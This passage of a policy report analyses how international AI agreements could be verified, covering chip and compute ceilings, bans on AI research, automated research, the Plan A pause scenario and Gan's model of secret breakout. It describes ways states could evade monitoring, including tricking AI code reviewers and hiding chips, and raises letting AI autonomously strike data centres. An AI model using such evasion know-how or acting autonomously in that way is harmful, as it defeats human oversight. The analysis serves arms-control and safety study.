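| Ceiling | Computing power after four years, in H100-equivalents |
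|---|---|
| 1 million chips | 4 million |
| 200,000 new chips a year | 2.2 million |
| 1 million H100-equivalents in total | 1 million |

Under the first ceiling, the country can replace every old chip with one four times as fast, just as the superpowers put MIRVed missiles into existing silos. The production ceiling slows this down, because at the end of the four years the country is still using chips from each earlier year. Only the ceiling on total computing power is unaffected by faster chips.

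However, none of the three ceilings accounts for better training methods. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, it would rise 81-fold in four years. The country's effective compute would then grow 81-fold under the strictest ceiling and 324-fold under the loosest. In this example, the choice of hardware unit makes a fourfold difference, much less than the 81-fold gain from algorithmic progress.

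A ceiling on the number of chips is the simplest to verify, since inspectors only have to count them. To enforce a ceiling on computing power, they also need a reliable figure for the speed of each type of chip. The manufacturer's figure is a good start, but a chip's speed depends on the format of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but its TPP is almost the same for both because TPP multiplies speed by the number of bits. Developers who learn to train models with 8-bit numbers can therefore do about twice as many operations in the same time on hardware with the same TPP. To account for this, the training limits in MIRI's draft count operations either as performed or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever gives the higher total.

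A chip's usefulness also depends on its memory and connections. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) consider adding measures of these to a limit on AI training. They conclude that the measures are too complex and variable to serve as the main trigger, though inspectors could use them in further checks. The American experience with connection speed supports their caution. But memory bandwidth matters a lot for running models, because a chip must read many of a model's parameters from memory as it generates each piece of text. A measure based only on processing power would rate the H100 and the H200 as nearly identical, although the H200's faster memory makes it better at this work.

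They also mention proposals to regulate clusters that can perform 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s at full speed, or about 6,000 times as large as the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. A government could enforce such a high limit with far fewer inspections, but the limit would work only if every dangerous model required a cluster that large.

A production ceiling limits how fast a country can add chips after it leaves the agreement, though it does nothing about the chips the country already has. MIRI's draft would let the United States and China impose a yearly ceiling for this reason, high enough to replace old chips and allow modest growth. Building another advanced fab takes years and requires equipment from a few suppliers, so the other parties would have time to notice. Counting fabs alone would be less effective, because a fab can increase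 its output or switch from phone processors to AI chips.

### Smaller clusters and wider stocks

If training methods became three times as efficient each year, one H100 could do the work of 16, the draft's limit, in about two and a half years. To keep the rule equally strict, the parties would have to monitor individual chips. Scher and colleagues expect that the limit might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents, even though their draft also restricts research. They doubt that governments could or should monitor consumer computers.

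The limit is also much too high to stop people from running advanced models. According to Barnett, the parameters of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so an unmonitored cluster at the limit could hold one. The draft accepts this for the models of 2025, but if someone released a dangerous model of similar size, counting clusters of more than 16 chips would not prevent its use.

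Barnett notes that legal sales are rapidly increasing the number of AI chips in smaller countries, while smuggled chips leave no reliable records. Negotiations could make this worse, since a government that expects a ban has a reason to stockpile chips before it takes effect. Barnett considers wide proliferation effectively irreversible and recommends that governments encourage small customers to rent computing power remotely instead of buying chips. This would keep most of the hardware in large data centres, where inspectors could find it, but it would make customers more dependent on the countries and companies that own those data centres.

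New chip producers could also weaken these limits, though more slowly. Barnett thinks it unlikely that anyone will soon learn to make AI chips without today's enormous factories. An established industry such as China's could still expand with conventional factories, and export controls give China an added reason to do so. MIRI's draft agreement would deny countries outside it both AI chips and the equipment to make them. This is meant to persuade those countries to join, but it would also give them a similar reason to develop their own chip production.

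Even perfect monitoring leaves the chips in place, so a country that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days. The other parties would know about the breach at once, but might have less than two weeks to respond. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because current AI systems are useful, and because they hope strong verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough.

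### Hardware limits compared with limits on models and algorithms

Hardware limits take effect earlier than tests of finished models, and inspectors can count chips and factories, but those counts are a poor guide to what a particular model can do.

| Limit on | What inspectors examine | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips or computing power | Factories, shipments and data centres | Can prevent a large run before it starts | Also restricts harmless uses of the same chips |
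| Training compute | Operations in each training run | Leaves smaller runs and other computing alone | Misses gains from better methods and from inference |
| Tested capability | The trained model | Comes closest to measuring the danger | Applies only once the model exists |
| Algorithms | The work of researchers | Slows the progress that weakens the other limits | Has no unit to count |

A drawback of limiting chips is that it also restricts harmless uses. An online shop and an AI laboratory may use the same chips, and the November 2026 export rule had to exempt the recommendation systems of retailers and social media companies. A limit on training compute can leave such uses alone, but a government needs access to data centres to tell them apart from training.

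The limits also depend on one another. Inspectors cannot verify a ban on large training runs unless they know where the chips are, and a list of chips does little without a rule about what their owners may do with them. MIRI's draft links the two by capping clusters at a size that would need about two years to reach the draft's training limit. Because the cluster limit is based on the training limit, any improvement in training methods weakens both.

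## Limits on AI research itself

Governments could lower a compute threshold or cluster limit each time training methods improve. Alternatively, they could restrict the research that produces the improvements, so that the original number stays strict for longer.

Whether other countries can check such a restriction depends on the stage of the work it covers. Tests are often large enough for outsiders to observe, as with the missile flights that a MIRV test ban would have prohibited. Laboratory research happens indoors with ordinary equipment, so a country can do a great deal of it without anyone abroad noticing.

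### Weapons work under the nuclear test bans

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996, which has never entered into force, would extend the ban to underground explosions. Its preamble describes ending nuclear explosions as a way of "constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons". Neither treaty limits the number of weapons, but designers who cannot explode a new warhead have less assurance that it works. Explosions are also hard to hide. The CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force, describes a verification system with a global network of monitoring stations, a data centre in Vienna and on-site inspections.

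The test-ban treaty's purpose is broader than its obligations. CTBTO's *Text of the Treaty* says the treaty is meant to stop the development of new nuclear weapons and prevent upgrades to existing ones. But it bans only nuclear explosions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*, an American legal analysis. The United States understood that it could keep designing, developing and producing nuclear weapons, replacing their parts and flight-testing their components. It could also model explosions on computers, fuse tiny pellets of fuel with lasers, and run *subcritical* experiments, which use explosives to put plutonium under pressure without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. It ran 28 subcritical experiments between 1997 and August 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. The *Article-by-Article Analysis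 of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* also says that the treaty makes new types of weapon harder to develop but does not prohibit them.

During the talks, the negotiators rejected a proposal to ban preparations for a test as well. They considered it unnecessary, too difficult to define, and too complicated and costly to verify. The United States also wanted to be able to resume testing if it ever withdrew. A ban on AI research would have to cover work at a much earlier stage than preparations for a test.

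### Large experiments and small ones

The closest thing in AI to a nuclear test is a training run large enough to show whether a method works at scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports, based on accounts by industry researchers, that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in larger ones. A ban on large training runs is therefore already partly a test ban, because it stops developers from confirming that a new method is worth using.

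But much useful research needs few chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and adds up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in about 11 hours. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, since many were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Testing them could still require many chips at once.

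Barnett then estimated that capping researchers' compute at either eight H100s or the amount used to train GPT-2 would have prevented only about half of the innovations. MIRI's draft agreement would leave clusters of 16 H100s unmonitored.

These figures leave out failed experiments and most later checks at larger scale, so the researchers used more compute than the figures show. But they had little reason to economise and may have needed less than they used. Barnett also covered only pre-training and only open models. Research may become easier to detect, because the compute used for innovations that needed a significant amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues to 2028, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's ceiling for a single training run.

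### What the draft agreement would prohibit

Scher and colleagues would restrict research that brings superintelligence materially closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. This includes research on training methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the compute it needs. It also includes research on training across unmonitored sites, on manufacturing AI chips, and on faster or more efficient chip designs.

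An international technical body would divide this work into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and prohibited research. Governments could not fund, teach, host or publish prohibited research, or help anyone else do so. The wording is broad so that it covers, for example, a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each government would also have to set penalties and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries.

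Research on particular applications would be exempt if it did not advance general abilities. The draft's examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that a compute limit fails without them. Better methods would keep weakening the limit. Researchers might also find an alternative to today's machine learning that needs far less compute, and counting chips would offer little protection against it. Scher and colleagues think much more efficient methods probably exist, because people learn from far less data than current models do.

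The words "significantly" and "dramatically" could exempt small improvements that add up to a large one. Twelve improvements of 10 per cent each would together make training about three times as efficient (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1), though none is dramatic alone. The version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* omits these qualifiers and restricts any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier models, along with all research into AI beyond machine learning. That would cover the small improvements, but also a great deal of ordinary computer science.

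### How inspectors could check

Scher lists 28 measures for verifying restrictions on research but does not settle which research governments should ban. He groups the measures by target and ranks them informally within each group by cost and benefit. He does not estimate how likely each measure is to detect a violation. The table gives his judgement of the main ones.

| Measure | Target | Scher's assessment |
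|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects | Among the most effective, and easy to set up |
| Intelligence gathering | Secret projects | Among the most effective, but AI research seems harder to find than past weapons programmes |
| Lie detectors | Researchers and officials | Unproven for screening, but may prompt further investigation |
| Automated review of code | Declared organisations | Among the best for this target, if inspectors can confirm that every review happens and that nobody tricks the reviewing AI |
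| Signed statements from employees | Declared organisations | Cheap, but ineffective against a highly competent violator |
| Review of training methods | Monitored clusters | Especially valuable, but blind to secret data centres |
| Monitoring of inference | Monitored clusters | Gives high confidence only if it covers virtually all relevant clusters |
| Tests for unexplained gains in capability | Finished models | Can justify an investigation but cannot prove a violation |

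Small experiments leave the least evidence. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s. Improvements in training data are also hard to detect. Large experiments are easier to find because they need many chips, and so is chip research, because it depends on a few suppliers of design software and a few factories. Researchers also tend to write down their ideas and results, which investigators could find with a search warrant, and some who opposed the ban might publish openly.

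Reviewing training methods could make a secret discovery less useful. If a small hidden laboratory found a better method, it would have to submit its code to use the method on a large monitored cluster, and inspectors would see an unfamiliar method. The laboratory could still use the method on its own hidden chips.

Inspectors would also have a fairly small group of people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut research effort to 1 to 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls this speculative. If progress fell in proportion, a gain that now takes one year would take 10 to 100 years. The real slowdown could be much smaller, since the remaining effort might include a well-funded government programme.

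Under the draft, inspecting a suspected site requires consensus in an executive council that would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The version on the book's website requires only a majority of a 15-member council and gives the host country 24 hours to grant access. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further, letting members demand short-notice inspections that the host may not refuse, but no member has ever used this right.

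Scher remains uncertain how easy it would be to verify research restrictions. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

### Objections to banning research

Many people would object to a government deciding which ideas scientists may pursue, but Scher and colleagues cite precedents. Since 1946 American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment it is created, even when a private citizen produces it. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Biologists set a voluntary precedent at the 1975 Asilomar conference, where they agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

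Neither case is a very close parallel to limits on AI research. Nuclear secrecy began inside a government project, whereas AI methods are already openly published and private companies have them. The Asilomar guidelines covered specific experiments, not a field's main line of work.

Scher acknowledges that governments could also use the monitoring for political repression. His colleagues on the draft reply that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of it. That reply persuades only those who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Choosing less intrusive methods is a better answer, and whistleblower channels are among the least intrusive and most effective. Software that records everything a researcher does at work is harder to defend.

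The overlap between safety and capability research may be the most difficult objection in practice. Developers use human ratings of a model's answers to train it to behave as they intend, and the same technique makes the model more useful. Barnett's 2025 paper counts it as a source of algorithmic progress. The negotiators of the test bans faced a similar problem with peaceful nuclear explosions, which China wanted to keep. They banned those too, because any nuclear explosion could provide military benefits.

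MIRI's draft cannot use the same solution, because it would lift the restrictions only after safety research had succeeded. It would instead let borderline work continue as controlled research and have officials rule on individual cases. Scher suggests that researchers register their plans in advance, but admits that predicting what research will lead to is inherently difficult. Officials who feared missing something dangerous would have reason to refuse safety work, and refusing it would prolong the ban.

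Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* that a government that refuses to admit inspectors to its military data centres would probably also keep them out of classified research programmes. Even if it had no such programmes, rivals would want proof. The main counterargument is that there are few top researchers, and others would notice if many of them stopped publishing and changed jobs. But Scher and colleagues concede that a small project on an unusual approach might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

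Researchers could also move to a country outside the agreement, and methods can cross borders even more easily, because an algorithmic secret may be a single idea that someone can explain in conversation. Scher proposes that officials review controlled research before publication, which would slow the spread of new methods but could not recall those already public. As a precedent for keeping researchers from leaving, Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. AI researchers earn far more than those scientists did, so a similar programme would be expensive.

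### When AI systems do the research

Interviews, job records and whistleblowers are useful only while research depends on people. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". This system can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

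OpenAI also reported that AI agents did 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday. People still decide what needs doing, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the figure measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

Its competitor Anthropic has published similar evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce the results of about 20 per cent of the published papers in one benchmark in 2024, and had nearly mastered it 15 months later. The company's model Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, but human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but the company believed it had not doubled its speed, a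 much smaller effect than the share of code might suggest (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)).

Such estimates are uncertain even inside the companies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and warned that staff surveys on this subject are hard to calibrate. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. If algorithmic progress did run twice as fast, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold. Experiments would still need chips, and researchers disagree about how much a chip shortage would slow automated research.

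Automation would make a secret project easier to hide because fewer people would know about it. Suppose each participant has a 2 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year. With 200 participants, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

With ten people and a large number of AI agents, it falls to about 0.18. Inspectors would then depend much more on finding the chips, but Scher notes that small models able to do research might run on consumer hardware. On the other hand, he thinks intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of people.

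The change also undermines an assumption in MIRI's draft, which would let people keep using existing models. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that running those models would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. The companies' 2026 figures make that judgment harder to defend for newer models. If an agreement allowed their use, verifiers would have to check that nobody was using them for prohibited research, which a user could disguise as ordinary programming.

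Governments could instead try to prevent models from becoming good at AI research. One possibility Scher suggests is limiting code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and requiring a low score on tests of research ability. But testers cannot yet determine the full extent of a model's abilities, and the code limit would make models worse at ordinary software work. The limit would not affect existing models, and a government that deleted one could not prove to a rival that it had kept no copy.

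## How an AI pause weakens after it is signed

An agreement to pause AI development can weaken even if both countries comply and its limits are still well chosen, because companies keep installing new chips during the pause. A country that secretly resumes research in the third year has far more computing power than it would have had in the first, so it needs less time to overtake a rival that is still complying. This leaves the rival less time to respond, even though neither country's AI improved before the violation.

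New START had a similar weakness, since a country could leave warhead places on its missiles empty and fill them when the treaty ended. But each missile has a fixed number of places, while a stock of chips can grow many times over during a pause.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published Plan A, a detailed scenario for such a pause. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

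*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of such agreements, summarises the timetable. The two governments make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Before the pause, companies keep training models in monitored data centres, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. They use the pause to work out how to make more powerful systems safe, with help from the AI they already have.

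Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the plan, explains that verification starts with the chips. Both countries would send auditors to the chip factories and trace existing chips through customer records, then move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which the other side could inspect. The project expects to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The blogger thinks the monitoring technology could be ready in one to two years, which is more optimistic than the two to five years MIRI's draft cites for tamper-resistant devices on chips.

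The plan assumes that each country will hide what it can. The project estimates that China could secretly keep 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power if it began diverting chips a year before the deal, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* (2026). Astral Codex Ten reports that a hidden project of about that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is one reason the pause is temporary. The others are that arms agreements tend to collapse and that better methods will eventually let people train dangerous models on ordinary hardware.

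*AI 2040* presents the deal's survival until 2040 as uncertain. It puts the chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years at roughly 48 per cent, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. It gives Plan A only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening at all.

### Catching up with a frozen leader

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers a more direct way to cheat, in which a country secretly restarts its main AI programme. The model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research, and the computing power in each country keeps doubling every six months:

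K(t) = K₀ × 2^(t/6)

where *t* is in months. Research has diminishing returns, so four times the compute makes it only twice as fast. Research capacity therefore doubles every 12 months.

A follower that restarts makes progress through its own research and through *diffusion*, meaning that it learns from what the leader has already done. Its monthly progress is

own research + δ × (F − F_B)

where *F* and *F_B* are the capabilities of the leader and the follower, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows and its AI improves. Diffusion is fast while the gap is wide and fades as the follower closes in. For this reason, the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that stands still, although it is only six months behind.

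If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed *a*, the time it would need to close a gap *G* would be

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

For the catch-up time to be 12 months with a six-month lag, δG/a must be about 3.9, so diffusion initially provides 80 per cent of the follower's progress. After a year of the pause, *a* has doubled and *G* is unchanged, which halves the ratio and shortens the catch-up time to 8.2 months. After two years it is 5.1 months. Gan's full model, which also lets research accelerate during the catch-up, gives 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

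Inspectors who could detect a secret restart within ten months would catch it in time at the start of the pause, but not a year later. The leader also needs time to restart its own programme, so Gan subtracts this delay from the catch-up time to get the response window.

### How much monitoring each country will pay for

More monitoring could make up for a shorter window, but only if the two countries are willing to pay for it. Gan assigns a value of 1 to each country's survival and a further 4 to strategic control, which the two countries share equally unless one gains a decisive lead. Gan sets the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, while pausing subtracts 0.2.

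| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival responds too late | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Cheating pays best if it succeeds. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts and both countries race, so the cheat gets only 1.0. Suppose monitoring would expose a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month. The chance of exposing it within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw), and cheating does not pay if

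m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) ≈ 0.383

Monitoring at that rate costs each country 27*m*. A country gains 1.5 from pausing together instead of racing, so it will accept the agreement only if

m ≤ 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.056

Both conditions can hold only while the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The table shows the position at different points in a planned 36-month pause, assuming a restart takes no time to organise.

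| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Monitoring needed, *m* | Value of pausing after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The value in the last column falls below 1.0, the value of racing, at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would still be technically possible, but neither country would want to pay for it.

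That date moves a good deal when Gan changes one input at a time:

| Change | Catch-up time needed, in months | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |

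If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement is ruled out from the start, because the follower never needs more than 12 months to catch up. If monitoring costs half as much, the date of month 31.8 reflects a limit of the model, not a breakdown of the agreement. By then, so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up.

Matched safety research helps without slowing the follower. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the risk of catastrophe during a compliant pause by 32 per cent. In the game, this reduction lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 6.8 per cent when both countries pause, and raises the value of pausing to 2.6. Each country then has less to gain from cheating and will pay more to prevent it. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research adds more than about 27 per cent to the cost of monitoring.

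Under these conditions, a country would lose on average by cheating, but any single attempt would not be likely to fail. At the start of the pause, the minimum level of monitoring would expose a secret restart in time in only 32 per cent of cases. A government that insisted on exposing 90 per cent in time would need a monitoring level of *m* = ln(10)/12 ≈ 0.19, about three and a half times as much as either country would accept. Most defence ministries would probably want a rate closer to 90 per cent.

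### How far the dates depend on the assumptions

Gan describes the dates as conditional on the chosen inputs, not as estimates of how long a treaty would last. The paper acknowledges that no evidence supports the values it assigns to survival and control. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, so the example is not independent evidence about Plan A. The length of an unrestricted AI takeoff matters much less. Doubling it from 18 to 36 months moves the last date for cooperation only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

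In the model, a breakout is decisive once the follower passes the frozen leader. In Gan's simulation, however, a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the follower races ahead is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It does so in month 39.6, because the follower's research is so much slower. The response window would therefore matter as much as it does in the model only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, for example in a military confrontation.

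Gan also assumes the leader's window stays at 12 months, although the leader could cheat too and its compute would also grow. If the follower's time to respond shrinks in the same way, and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, cooperation ends at month 12.4.

The most doubtful assumption for Plan A is the size of the gap between the two countries. In the baseline, the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow. Plan A would make the gap much smaller. By 2040 the United States would have 35 per cent of the world's compute and China 20 per cent, and companies would have to publish their new algorithms, as Tom Davidson notes in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. In Gan's calculations, a follower with half the leader's compute and a six-month lag, relying only on its own research, catches up in six months. That is shorter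 than the critical window on the first day, so the countries could not agree to a pause at the baseline cost of monitoring. Halving that cost would make an agreement possible at first.

Plan A would also pause later than Gan's example, in which the leader pauses when AI can automate machine learning engineering. At the top of the model's scale, where AI surpasses human scientists, the same compute produces progress ten times as fast, so a secret restart near that level would close the same capability gap sooner.

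In the model, however, the follower can use its whole programme in secret. Under Plan A, most chips would be in audited data centres, and a project outside them would have only the chips it had hidden. By the simple formula above, a project with 1 per cent of the follower's compute would do its own research a tenth as fast and need about 28 months to catch up instead of 12. Legal growth in the number of chips would not help it unless it could divert some of them. The shrinking window is therefore mainly a danger if a country can deceive the auditors in its declared data centres or is willing to expel them.

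The model also includes only the financial cost of monitoring. Inspections can reveal military secrets, and governments often refuse them for that reason. The model has no false alarms either, though one could lead a country to restart development and end the pause. Both omissions make the agreement look easier to sustain. But the model also leaves out repeated renewals, which might encourage cooperation because each country would have more to lose.

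### Whether a country would respond

Monitoring deters cheating only if the other country would act on what it finds. In the baseline, where a race has a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6, so the threat to restart is credible. In Gan's simulation of an AI race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent. At that level, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than race. Restarting would become the better choice only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the countries would then cooperate only until month 10.4.

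If racing carries a lower risk of catastrophe, such as 28 per cent, the threat to restart the race is credible from the beginning, but the countries gain so little from pausing that cooperation ends almost at once. In this model, an agreement needs a danger large enough to make monitoring worthwhile but small enough that a government would still risk a race.

Plan A relies on a different threat, called mutually assured compute destruction. According to Forethought, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and American chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. China's data centres would be in Canada and depend on messages from the United States. If one country cheated, the other would not have to catch up, as long as it acted in time.

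Davidson doubts that China would destroy US data centres if the United States broke the deal. Fear of retaliation discourages attacks in a nuclear standoff, but here it would discourage a country from punishing a violation, because the cheat could destroy that country's data centres in return. China would also end up weaker relative to the United States. Both countries would keep some chips in storage, in proportion to what they owned before the deal, so once the data centres were gone, the United States would have about ten times China's computing power instead of about twice as much. China would also have to destroy the factories and robots that could rebuild the data centres, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

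He suggests that governments could eventually let highly reliable AI systems act without human approval to bomb the data centres of a country that broke the agreement. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world's computing power within hours. Such a policy would also contradict the understanding Trump and Xi reportedly reached in November 2026 that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions.

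### What a cap on chips would change

In Gan's model, only growth in compute shortens the catch-up time, and compute grows fourfold a year. Davidson quotes a supplement to Plan A that projects fivefold annual growth from 2030 to 2033, but only 1.3-fold to twofold annual growth from 2034 to 2040. In Gan's baseline, compute grows about ninefold before cooperation ends. At Plan A's rates for the later years, that growth would take between about three and more than eight years, compared with a planned pause of five years.

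But Plan A would start its pause with a much larger stock of chips. The deal limits software progress from about 2030 while compute keeps growing, so the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, about five times as fast. Gan's square-root rule implies only 3.2 times as fast. Using the project's estimate, Davidson calculates that an explosion that would otherwise take a year could take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, or less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

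A cap on chips would slow or stop this. The table applies the simple catch-up formula to the three kinds of hardware ceiling in the earlier example, where the speed of new chips doubles every two years.

| Limit during the pause | Growth in computing power over four years | Follower's catch-up time after four years |
|---|---|---|
| None, at Gan's rate | 256-fold | 1.7 months |
| Number of chips | 4-fold | 8.2 months |
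| Yearly chip production | 2.2-fold | 9.7 months |
| Total computing power | None | 12 months |

After four years, the catch-up time is still above 6.89 months under all three ceilings. In this model, even an imperfect cap would therefore do more to preserve the agreement than halving the cost of monitoring. But a cap would do nothing about methods that researchers had published but companies were not allowed to use. Davidson counts these methods as part of the tinder, and a country that broke the agreement could adopt all of them at once.

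The cap also has drawbacks that the model leaves out. In the model, safety research depends on the share of compute a country devotes to it, so a smaller total does no harm. Plan A, however, calls for a great deal of compute to run very large numbers of AI researchers on the safety problem. Forethought also favors adding chips because larger models can reason in readable text. Developers who had to rely on better methods might get the same ability from smaller models whose reasoning people cannot read. New methods are also more likely than chips to leak to hidden projects.

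Davidson nevertheless leans towards limiting hardware first. If that proved wrong, governments could permit more chips, though building them would take time. If they built the chips first and then could not monitor them well enough, they would have to destroy data centres and factories on which much of the economy depended. The AI Futures Project treats the question as open. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the plan would be easier to enforce if it limited compute instead of algorithms, and lists this version among the alternatives that deserve a full scenario.

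## Whether a weapon must mature before it can be limited

AI is still changing quickly, and one objection to all the proposed limits on it is that they come too early. On this view, a limit succeeds only once a technology is stable enough for governments to define it, count it and judge what they would be giving up.

MIRVs seem to be evidence against the claim that a weapon must mature before it can be limited, since a test ban could have stopped them in 1969 but not after the American tests ended. A single case proves little, though, and the claim is hard to test because "mature" can mean several things.

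### Three kinds of maturity

A technology is *technically stable* when its main features change slowly enough that a definition written now will still fit in ten years. Its *military worth is known* when governments have seen it used in war or have tested it enough to predict how it would perform. It is *widely deployed* when armed forces have it in service and plan around it.

A weapon can be mature in one of these senses but not the others. Chlorine was an ordinary industrial chemical by 1914, but nobody knew what it would achieve on a battlefield. American engineers had nearly finished developing MIRVs by the summer of 1969, but none was in service. Battleships in 1922, by contrast, were mature in every sense.

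### The case for waiting

Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) reviews attempts to restrict weapons from ancient India to the present. It explains the results of these attempts by their desirability and feasibility. *Desirability* weighs a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising it seems. *Feasibility* depends on clear rules, the ability to comply and to check compliance, and the number of states that must agree. Several of the cases show how early definitions fail.

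In 1868 European governments banned exploding and inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. They were reacting to a new Russian bullet that could explode inside a person. Armies now routinely breach the weight limit by firing tracer rounds and small grenades, but they have generally still avoided bullets designed to explode in the body, which the ban was meant to prevent.

The Hague declaration of 1899 on poison gas covered only gas delivered by projectiles. At Ypres in April 1915, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French lines. Germany answered protests by saying that the declaration did not mention canisters. The 1907 Hague rules against bombarding "undefended" towns had a similar weakness, because their drafters did not foresee how little defences could do against aircraft. In 1939 Germany claimed that it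 could lawfully bomb Warsaw because the city was defended.

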